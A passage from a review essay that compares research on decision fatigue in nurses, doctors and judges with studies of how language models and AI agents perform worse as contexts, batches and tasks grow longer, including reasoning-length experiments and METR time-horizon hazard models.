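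| Emergency referral | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from specific duties | 7.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Antibiotics (respiratory infections only) | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Spinal X-ray (low back pain only) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Emergency referrals and duty exemptions change through the morning and return partly or fully to their earlier levels after lunch, which looks like fatigue followed by recovery. Sick leave falls all day, and lunch makes almost no difference. Antibiotic prescriptions and X-rays show no steady trend, although Gutman and colleagues chose them because earlier research suggested they were sensitive to fatigue. The antibiotic result conflicts with the 2014 study.

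Gutman and colleagues interpret the changes as signs of fatigue, but the mix of patients may also have changed during the day. A soldier who wakes up too ill to work probably goes to the clinic early, which would make sick leave more common in the morning. The analysis accounted for differences between doctors but not for how ill the patients were at each hour. With two million appointments, even slight differences in patients' illness would be statistically significant.

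*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) comes closer to testing fatigue, because it measured time since a break. It covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. The cautious choice was to arrange for the caller to see another health professional the same day. The odds of that choice rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break, and by an average of 49% from the end of one break to the start of the next. For example, nurses who made the cautious choice for 50% of callers just after a break would make it for about 60% just before the next one. Time since the start of the shift made no significant difference. This suggests that breaks restored the nurses fully or, because breaks were not assigned at random, that something else about the calls changed between them.

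### The Swedish test and the trap of time of day

Time of day can be a misleading measure of fatigue, as Andersson and colleagues found in their own data. Before planning their main study, they explored 203,100 judgments by 200 nurses at 1177, a Swedish telephone advice service. Nurses rated calls as more urgent later in the day, which could happen if fatigue made them more cautious. But when they compared tired and rested nurses under similar conditions in the same data, they found no sign of a fatigue effect, with Bayes factors above 45 in favour of no difference.

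The main data showed the same misleading pattern. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. The odds of a call getting that rating were about 54% higher at midnight than at 8 a.m., a bigger rise than the Scottish study found between breaks.

A change in who calls is the more likely explanation. People with minor complaints may wait until morning, and those who would normally visit a local clinic may call when it is closed. Ratings within shifts also support this explanation, because the highest rating seemed to become more common as afternoon and night shifts went on, but not during morning shifts, when nurses should be tiring too.

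The main study therefore relied on two fairer comparisons. The first compared nurses on overlapping shifts on weekday afternoons between 1 and 5 p.m. Nurses on the morning shift had by then worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The same nurses worked both kinds of shift on different days. This comparison covered 9,648 calls to 143 nurses.

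The second comparison used calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. It included only cases where a nurse took at least five calls before the break and at least five after it, with no more than five minutes between calls. Most of the 231,076 calls in the study, which involved 174 nurses, could not provide a fair test, and this comparison used 4,940 calls to 77 nurses.

The researchers fixed these rules before they had access to the new data. Researchers who had found evidence of fatigue also helped to shape the plan. Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows that the reviewers included Julia Allan, the first author of the Scottish study, and Mona Maier, who led the systematic review. The reviewers worried at first that some afternoon nurses would be hours into their work by 5 p.m., but the researchers' explanation reassured them. They also proposed the 40-minute limit,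 to avoid mistaking other work for a break.

Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would rely more on their own usual rating for each type of call and would give higher urgency ratings, but the results supported neither prediction.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimate (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in shift vs early | Urgency | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
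| Late in shift vs early | Usual rating | odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Before break vs after | Urgency | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |
| Before break vs after | Usual rating | odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |

An odds ratio above 1 would mean that nurses gave their usual rating more often when they were more tired. Around breaks, both estimates are the opposite of what the fatigue hypothesis predicts. The nurses were about as likely to consult someone else when tired as when fresh. Calls were very slightly longer before a break than after it, but very slightly shorter late in a shift than early.

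The Bayes factors make the case against fatigue look stronger than it is. They depend on how large an effect the researchers assume fatigue would have. Andersson and colleagues used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 for this effect, although urgency ratings can differ by at most four points. Most of that distribution therefore covers impossible effects, which tilts the Bayes factors against the fatigue hypothesis if the true effect is small.

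A narrower distribution is fairer, such as one whose standard deviation matches the effect the study was designed to detect (a d of 0.20 or an odds ratio of 1.5). With that distribution, the published estimates still favour no effect around breaks by 10 to 1 or more. The shift comparison becomes much less decisive, favouring no effect on usual ratings by only about 2 to 1 and slightly favouring an effect on urgency, by about 1.4 to 1.

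The study is better evidence against large effects than against small ones. It was designed to detect an effect half the size of the decline at the orthopaedic clinic. In simulations with the final sample sizes, the shift comparison detected an effect of that size every time, and the break comparison did so about 90% of the time. The intervals in the table exclude effects that large in the predicted direction but do not rule out smaller ones. A d of 0.05 on urgency is equivalent to rating one caller in 14 one step higher, and the top of the interval is equivalent to one in seven.

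These tests could also miss some kinds of fatigue. If tired nurses became more erratic, overrating some callers and underrating others, the average urgency might not change, and they might use their usual ratings less often. The researchers had no independent check of which ratings were right. They also did not ask the nurses how tired they felt, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls, some of which the nurses may have spent on paperwork. The software that guided the nurses through symptoms may have kept their judgments steady.

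The Swedish and Scottish results are hard to reconcile because the jobs are so similar. The Swedish break comparison is less sensitive than it looks, because it averages a nurse's first five calls after a break, and fatigue may return during those calls. If a Swedish nurse took eight calls between breaks and became more cautious at the Scottish rate, the last five calls would come three places later, on average, than the first five. That would raise the odds of a cautious decision by about 17%, or a d of roughly 0.09, but the upper end of the Swedish interval for urgency is only 0.02. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different decisions. Still, the Swedish study is more convincing because the researchers committed to an analysis in advance. It does not support the idea that a normal shift makes nurses much more cautious or more reliant on habit.

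### Present workload and accumulated tiredness

Decisions can also change during a shift because a person is busier at that moment. In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) use two years of records from a San Francisco emergency department to separate this effect from accumulated tiredness. Doctors there look after several patients at once, and chance largely determines which patients arrive when and which doctor gets them.

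The researchers predicted how demanding each patient would be, using only what staff knew before treatment, such as the main complaint, vital signs and the triage nurse's score. They measured a doctor's load by adding up these predictions for the doctor's other patients over the previous 90 minutes. They compared the same doctor under heavier and lighter loads, with similar patients, at the same time of day and point in the shift, and controlled for the doctor's load earlier in the shift. A long day therefore cannot easily explain the differences they found.

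Doctors ordered 19% more of the common tests under the heaviest fifth of loads than under the lightest fifth, but 16% fewer of the rarer tests that can identify a particular diagnosis. They seem to have replaced thinking with routine testing. Load had no effect on medication orders, which are more standardised and take less thought.

Doctors were also 28% more likely to admit a patient to hospital when their load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. This result is less certain because it uses the highest load during the whole visit, and sicker patients may stay longer, which gives the load more time to peak. But the extra patients admitted by busy doctors were healthier than those they usually admitted, which suggests the doctors were being cautious.

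Comparing decisions made at different hours of the day makes it easy to mistake workload for tiredness. A doctor who is running late at 4 p.m. may be busier than at 8 a.m., as well as more tired. The direction of the change can also mislead. Trinh and colleagues expected fatigue to make doctors order fewer tests, whereas a heavy current workload made the emergency doctors order more.

Fatigue and workload also call for different remedies. Rest may help a tired doctor, but it does not reduce the number of patients waiting for a decision. Handel and colleagues calculate that assigning patients with each doctor's load in mind would reduce both testing and admissions, without adding doctors or changing how many patients each one sees.

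Telephone nurses deal with one caller at a time, so their load at any moment may be much the same in the seventh hour as in the first. That could be one reason Andersson and colleagues found so little change. An AI agent deep in a long task is in some ways more like the emergency doctor, because text from its earlier work is still in its context when it makes the next decision.

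## Experiments that change only the text a model sees

To study fatigue in a nurse, researchers have to wait until the nurse has worked most of a shift. With a language model, they can skip the work and paste in the text it would have produced. The usual experiment gives one copy of the model a problem alone and another copy the same problem after a long document, an earlier conversation or a series of other cases. If the second copy does worse, the reason cannot be that its problem was harder, an explanation that studies of judges and doctors struggle to rule out.

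These experiments can also separate having worked hard from having a lot to keep track of, which usually go together in people. Researchers can put 64,000 tokens of irrelevant text in a model's context before it has solved anything.

### Longer inputs

Context rot is the decline in a model's performance as its context grows. It is also the title of a 2025 report by the company Chroma, cited in *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026). According to *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), Du and others found in 2025 that longer contexts can harm performance even when the model retrieves the relevant passage perfectly. The harm remained in an artificial set-up that forced models to attend only to the relevant tokens. These results suggest that the decline isn't only due to models overlooking the relevant passage.

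Laban and others studied conversations instead of long documents. They split an instruction into pieces that together contained the same information, and gave the model the pieces over several turns. Performance dropped significantly. The models made wrong assumptions in early turns and then relied on them too heavily. This looks like the kind of failure in which a person misunderstands a brief and does bad work all day without being tired.

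LOCA-bench (Zeng et al.) tests agents on 15 tasks of the kind an office assistant might do, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website into a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but the amount of data the agent has to read varies from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks at the shortest length and 15% at the longest, and GPT-5.2 fell from 72% to 21%. Some of the failures look like mistakes a tired person might make. One agent had to find certain products in a shop with more than 200, looked at the first 100, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

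However, LOCA-bench changes more than the surrounding text. A bigger catalogue takes more work to search, and the extra steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake. The longest tasks also exceeded Claude Opus 4.5's context window of 200,000 tokens.

At 128,000 tokens, deleting old tool results or summarising the history changed success rates by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance with 75 runs per condition. Letting the agents write code that called the tools and returned only the final result raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 39% to 49% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 11% to 24%. Keeping clutter out of the context seems to help more than clearing it away later, although code also makes it easier to search a whole catalogue.

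Newer models do well on simple tasks with long inputs. GPT-5.4 scored between 93% and 95% on RULER, a standard long-context test that *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes as largely saturated for leading models. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several leading models did well on the easier versions, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks got harder.

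Some recent models lose accuracy at much shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell beyond 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that has to choose from a limited set of outputs. Jev's accuracy on one benchmark was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000. The longer inputs came with different questions, though, so part of that drop may be because the questions were harder.

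### Less reasoning about the same problem

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether a model made less effort, so Rodionov and colleagues also counted reasoning tokens. They gave five models the same problems under four conditions:

- alone
- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data
- as the second question in a conversation, after an unrelated problem
- in the same prompt as another, independent problem

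The problems were 400 olympiad-level mathematics questions and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test. The table gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, with average reasoning tokens per problem in brackets.

| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second in a conversation | With another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% (12,364) | 82.1% (6,939) | 83.8% (4,722) | 83.6% (7,279) |
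| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% (3,638) | 82.6% (2,047) | 78.5% (1,353) | 79.8% (2,219) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% (10,762) | 57.6% (3,711) | 72.5% (4,476) | 64.0% (7,466) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% (12,927) | 89.6% (10,922) | 88.7% (3,334) | 89.4% (7,918) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% (11,121) | 78.0% (7,619) | 73.2% (4,669) | 70.7% (7,635) |

Every model reasoned less in all three other conditions. The mathematics results were similar, except that Kimi K2 Thinking reasoned slightly longer when the problem came second in a conversation.

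Less reasoning did not always mean worse answers. Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer tokens when the question came second in a conversation, the largest cut in the study, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, or about two questions. When Shakespeare text came before the question, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points, or about 41 questions. Gemini may have been doing most of its reasoning after it had already reached the right answer. When Rodionov's team ran 30 of the mathematics problems 50 times each, the Shakespeare text lowered accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones.

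The subject of the added text made little difference. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 64.0% after Shakespeare and 63.5% after a series of mathematical lemmas and proofs, compared with 73.8% with the problem alone. The plays did not seem to confuse the models either. Qwen3-32B, which the team analyzed more closely, occasionally mentioned *Coriolanus* in its reasoning, but only to dismiss it as irrelevant.

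Most of the missing reasoning was the checking that normally follows a first answer. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 3,421 reasoning tokens without the plays and 2,375 with them. It reached its first candidate answer at about the same point, after 797 tokens without the plays and 698 with them. About 90% of the reduction therefore came after the first candidate answer.

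A resampling experiment shows that the text added before the problem itself makes the model stop. The team removed the last 64 tokens from almost complete reasoning and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones. They varied only the text before the problem, so the model continued the same reasoning each time.

| Result within the 64 new tokens | No added text | 128 added tokens | 16,000 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
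| Reasoning ends | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| "Wait" appears | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| "Alternatively" appears | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| "But" appears | 46% | 38% | 20% |

Words like "wait" and "alternatively" often introduce a double-check. In one case, after working out that 196 has nine divisors, the model decided to check once more when there was no added text or only 128 tokens of it, but gave its final answer when there were 16,000 tokens.

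The effect is less consistent in other models. When Gemma 4 31B continued reasoning it had first written without irrelevant text, it ended that reasoning about 35% of the time, whether or not the long irrelevant text was added. Putting an earlier exchange in the conversation raised the rate to 57%.

The added text also made Qwen3-32B report more confidence. When the team asked it to rate its own unfinished reasoning, it chose the highest rating 62% of the time with no added text and 90% with 16,000 tokens placed before the same reasoning. This may be why it checks less, although the experiment doesn't establish that. A tired person, by contrast, may stop checking while still having doubts.

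### How far this resembles fatigue

Adding a few hundred irrelevant tokens, about a page of text, cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning by 18%, even though the model had not solved or decided anything beforehand. This drop in effort looks like fatigue, but its cause looks different. Human fatigue seems to depend on effort, so a page of irrelevant text at the start of a task should not tire anyone.

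The paired problems allow a more direct test, because each mathematics problem appeared once first and once second. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost in each position, compared with seeing the problem alone.

| Model | Loss when first of two | Loss when second of two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.7 | 16.5 |
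| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.8 | 12.8 |

If solving one problem caused something like fatigue, scores should fall mainly on the second. But the models lost an average of about 10 points on the first problem and only about 4 more on the second. Most of the harm therefore came from having two problems in the prompt, which is more like an emergency doctor having several patients than a nurse reaching the end of a shift. Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2 Thinking did lose a further 9 and 6 points on the second problem, as would be expected from fatigue. On programming problems, however, gpt-oss-120b did better on the second problem, solving 86% of those that came second and 51% of those that came first.

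Removing the text is the nearest equivalent to a break. Rodionov and colleagues took the complete reasoning that models had written with Shakespeare's plays earlier in the context, added an instruction to check everything again, and either kept the plays or removed them. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays and to 71.8% without them, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, rising from 67.8% to 69.3% without the plays, compared with 74.5% on the problems alone. One reason may be that the old reasoning, including any mistakes, was still in the context.

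Prompting the models to reason as much as possible and take no shortcuts did not solve the problem. After Shakespeare, this prompt raised accuracy by 2.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 3.9 for Gemma 4 31B, but lowered it by 2.2 for gpt-oss-120b. Without the plays, it changed accuracy by about a point or less. The prompt may have helped two of the three models more when their context was long, which would fit the comparison with a tired worker, but differences this small on 400 problems are weak evidence. The plays still shortened the reasoning. With either prompt, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was 51% shorter after Shakespeare.

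Rodionov's team found that further training restored most of a model's reasoning effort but not its accuracy. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, a small open model, on examples that often began with irrelevant text or conversations. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation cut the model's reasoning by 40% and its accuracy on the easier mathematics problems from 94.5% to 89.1%. Afterwards, the same amount of conversation cut its reasoning by only 9%, but accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. Reduced effort, which is central to the usual account of decision fatigue, therefore can't fully explain the worse answers, at least in this model.

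These conditions are artificial, and Rodionov and colleagues did not test agents carrying out tasks. However, *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) reports that agents' responses also get shorter during runs of several hours.

### The Fatigue Index

Some researchers have used the word fatigue for a decline within a single answer. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied how models become repetitive as they write. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals:

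- **Attention to the prompt (A).** When a model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. This signal is the share of attention in the model's last layer that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt.
- **Drift (D).** This is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.
- **Entropy (E).** This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is low when the model is almost sure what comes next.

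The index at token t is

FI_t = 0.40 · φ_A(A_t) + 0.25 · φ_D(D_t) + 0.35 · φ_E(E_t)

Each φ turns a signal into a penalty between 0 and 1. The attention penalty is 1 minus the share of attention on the prompt. The drift penalty rises with distance up to a cap. The entropy penalty is zero between 3.8 and 5.0 and rises on either side. If a model gives 10% of its attention to the prompt, has drifted halfway to the cap and has an entropy of 1.9, half the lower limit, the penalties are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and the index is 0.66. Marwah and colleagues chose the weights on theoretical grounds instead of fitting them to data.

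They compared nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Their tests of prediction mostly used another small model, OPT-2.7B, which wrote at most 120 tokens per answer, about a paragraph. Over whole answers, the index's correlation with the amount of repetition ranged from 0.82 to 0.86 on three sets of questions. On one set, the index identified the most repetitive quarter of answers with an AUROC of 0.976. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen repetitive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper's abstract gives different figures, a correlation of 0.94 and an AUROC of 0.95.

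Part of this success is close to circular, as Marwah and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model that is repeating itself usually gives the next token a high probability, so repetitive text tends to have low entropy. Entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.954. Attention alone scored 0.307, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the signal with the largest weight seems to have predicted in the wrong direction. Attention to the prompt also tends to fall simply because the text gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly, the first 64 tokens would get 33% of it in a 192-token context and 4% in a 1,446-token one.

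The timing doesn't suggest fatigue either. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens, or a few words, and then more slowly. It averaged about 0.82, well above the proposed alarm threshold of 0.50, so the alarm would be on for most of a typical answer. Over the first 20 tokens, the index's correlation with repetition was only about 0.4, which makes it a poor early warning.

Marwah and colleagues call "cognitive fatigue" a deliberate analogy and warn against taking it literally. The warning is easy to miss in *Chatsparent* (2026), a demonstration that displays the index on a gauge and applies simple fixes as the model generates text. Calling a decline "fatigue" does not show that it has anything in common with human fatigue. The index measures repetition and its correlates, and the experiments did not test whether the decline depends on earlier effort or is reversed by a break.

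### Many separate judgments in one session

Few experiments come close to testing decision fatigue in language models, and the existing studies do only part of what a direct test would. Such a test would give a model hundreds of independent cases per session, place the same cases early in some sessions and late in others, and compare the answers with known correct ones. It would also let the model decide how much to reason, so that its effort could fall.

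The closest experiment is Temkit's *AMEL* (2026). Twelve models made yes-or-no judgments about 63 items: whether code was ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. They judged each item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 judgments of other items. Temkit scripted the earlier answers so that they were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Scripted answers are a reasonable substitute for the model's own, since the model receives only text either way.

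The earlier judgments changed a model's usual verdict in 15.3% of comparisons, but overall, 50 of them had no more effect than five. Decision fatigue should grow with the number of decisions, just as the Scottish nurses seemed to become more cautious as they made more decisions between breaks. However, a closer analysis of token probabilities in code review found that one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did keep changing between five judgments and 50.

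The direction in which the verdicts moved is less clear. Temkit concludes that earlier judgments push models towards "no", whatever the earlier answers were. But by the paper's formula, the negative scores after mostly "no" answers mean that models said "no" less often. Token probabilities in the two models tested also shifted towards "yes" after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories. The finding that 50 judgments have no more effect than five does not depend on the direction.

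Earlier judgments seem to shift a model's later judgments more than other conversation does. Temkit replaced the 50 earlier judgments with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, and gave two models the same code to review. The average shift fell from 30 to 5 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. This is the most suggestive parallel with decision fatigue, which is also supposed to come from making decisions, not just from working. But the shift was already complete after five judgments, which looks more like a change of standard than fatigue.

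Temkit also had three small models judge 21 items in a row, with their earlier answers kept in the conversation. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. The order alone could explain this rise, since bad items should get a "no", though Temkit attributes it to the build-up of earlier answers. When Temkit mixed the good and bad items, there was no significant trend. These experiments also provide little evidence about effort or accuracy, because most of the models were limited to 100 tokens per answer and many of the items had no clearly correct verdict.

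Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, studied models that grade many items in one prompt. They had nine open models assess 2,000 social media comments for harm and 2,000 short student answers, in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. One model marked a student's answer correct when it graded that answer alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third.

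Reshuffling changed 11% to 22% of decisions in the five smaller models and 6% to 15% in the four larger ones. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, had a much smaller effect. Batching made the smaller models less consistent but not much less accurate. Their agreement with human labels, measured by AUROC, was at most 0.033 lower in batches than when they judged items alone, and was sometimes slightly higher. On an easier task, rating reviews, reshuffling changed fewer than 4% of decisions.

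As in Temkit's experiment, most of the change came early. Batches of five changed 9% to 16% of decisions compared with judging each item alone, and batches of fifty changed 12% to 23%. Xie and Alanwar also kept some items in place and reordered the rest of the batch. This changed 4% of decisions on the first item and 10% to 12% on items at later positions, with little difference between the middle and the end. A verdict thus becomes less stable once the model has judged another item, but its position after that seems to matter little.

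Some batch effects are stronger near the start of the list than near the end. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judging several criteria in one prompt lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of the two models tested became more lenient at every position in the list, but much more so in the early and middle parts than near the end. A fatigued judge should instead become more lenient toward the end.

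The longest runs of judgments come from Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. Eight commercial models labelled 3,962 tweets in batches of one to 1,000. Six lost less than two points of accuracy when they labelled 100 tweets at a time instead of one. If accuracy fell steadily through a batch, an average loss of two points would mean a loss of about four by the hundredth tweet, so any fatigue in these six models was slight. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even in batches of 1,000.

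The number of questions about each tweet mattered more than the amount of text. Asking for 25 labels per tweet instead of one lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.6 to 6.1 points. When Pipal and colleagues kept the prompt just as long but asked for only four labels, the models did as well as they did with a short four-label prompt. This seems to conflict with the finding that models did worse at olympiad mathematics when Shakespeare was added to the prompt. But labelling tweets is much easier, and six of the eight models had their reasoning turned off, so they did less checking that extra text could reduce.

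GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, the only models using reasoning, did decline sharply, losing 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. This is the closest result in these studies to a model wearing out after hundreds of decisions. However, the software could not read the format of many of their outputs, so the drop partly reflects a failure to produce a usable list. The researchers also ran each condition only once. Distinguishing fatigue from a general difficulty with huge batches would require knowing whether errors increased towards the end, but the article does not report accuracy by position.

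## Whether failure becomes likelier with each further step

An agent with a constant 1% chance of failing at each step completes only 37% of 100-step tasks, although its reliability never declines. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how long a task an agent can manage. If p is the chance of getting a step right and the agent can't undo a mistake, the success rate falls to 50% after H steps:

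H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If an agent has a constant 90% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing every step without error falls to about half after 7 steps. At 99% this takes 69 steps, and at 99.9% it takes 693. An agent that keeps failing at long tasks may therefore only need to be slightly more accurate at every step.

If agents tire, their hazard rate (the chance of failing at each step, given success so far) should rise as the work goes on. A success rate at a single task length can't show whether it does. Suppose one agent has a constant 2% chance of failing at each step, while another's chance rises evenly from 1% at the first step to 3% at step 100. Both complete 100 steps about 13% of the time, but the first completes 50 steps 36% of the time and the second 47%. To detect fatigue, researchers have to compare success rates at several task lengths or, better, record the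 step at which each run fails.

### A half-life for agents

METR gives skilled people and AI agents the same tasks, then records how long the people take and whether each of an agent's runs succeeds. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed that the results could be explained by an agent having the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. The agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then be a half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 25% of the time on two-hour tasks and about 6% of the time on four-hour tasks.

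The model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon, the length of task it can do with 80% reliability, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the original METR paper, put the 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons. People fit the model less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

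Gus Hamilton then fitted a curve that allows the hazard rate to change, and in February 2026 Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The curve is the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

S(t) is the chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time t. s stretches or shrinks the curve, and k sets its shape. The hazard rate is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one.

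The shape parameter, k, matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the time horizon. The table gives the success rates that each value of k implies. Its first row is a hypothetical agent that becomes more likely to fail with each further step.

| Shape | A quarter of the horizon | At the horizon | Four times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5 (rising hazard) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
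| k = 0.6 (typical agent) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

An agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in its first minute, which appears to be the opposite of fatigue.

The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and that their estimates of how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20. Estimates for single models are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low k, like people. He was puzzled that its estimated k was similar to those of other agents.

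The pattern of hazard rates over a task also seems to have changed little as models improved, though newer agents failed less throughout. In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord points out that if the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the hazard rate must be falling by that factor at every stage of a task. The original data fit this well, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213.

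### Longer tasks are also harder

In all these curves, t is the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the number of steps the agent takes. A task that takes a person eight hours may also differ from a ten-minute one in ways other than length.

Jacob Hilton built an alternative explanation on this point in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and Hilton assumes that the hardest part decides the outcome. Imagine that the task draws one random number for each unit of its length, and the agent draws a fixed number of its own that reflects its ability. The agent succeeds if the highest number is one of its own. If the agent draws n_M numbers and the task draws n_T, the chance of success is

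n_M / (n_M + n_T)

At the time horizon, Hilton's model draws as many numbers for the task as for the agent. For a task four times as long, it draws four for every one of the agent's, so the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the same as on the Weibull curve with k at 0.6. But the agent in Hilton's model neither tires nor becomes steadier as it works, and only the difficulty of the task matters.

Hilton's model also predicts that success should fall with task length at a slope of 1 on a suitable scale. In METR's early data, the slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, while the slope for people was 0.56, further from the prediction. Hilton expects slopes slightly below 1 because errors in measuring task length flatten the curve. Hilton acknowledges that neither explanation is complete. A constant hazard rate ignores that agents sometimes recover from small errors, and Hilton's model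 ignores that they sometimes fail at parts easier than the hardest. Ord replied that it would be more natural to model a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty, all of which the agent has to pass.

There are good reasons to expect long tasks to include hard parts. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by someone who has worked at METR, suggests that long tasks require more judgment, more specialised knowledge and better time management. For instance, agents often persist with a failing approach when they should switch. These weaknesses would hurt an agent on long tasks even if its abilities did not decline as it worked. The essay also cautions against assuming that the time a task takes a human is proportional to the number of steps it takes an agent.

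Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a model that estimates each task's difficulty for AI separately from the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose steadily with each doubling. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. It is more likely that the tasks happen to have this pattern of difficulty than that agents hardly ever fail between the second minute and the thirtieth and then face a higher risk again, as a survival analysis of the same data would suggest.

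The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%, though the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

For the newest models, the part of the curve that would best distinguish these explanations is very hard to measure. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Testing it at four times its horizon would require tasks that take a skilled person 48 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that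 even its enlarged set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### How a falling average can hide a decline

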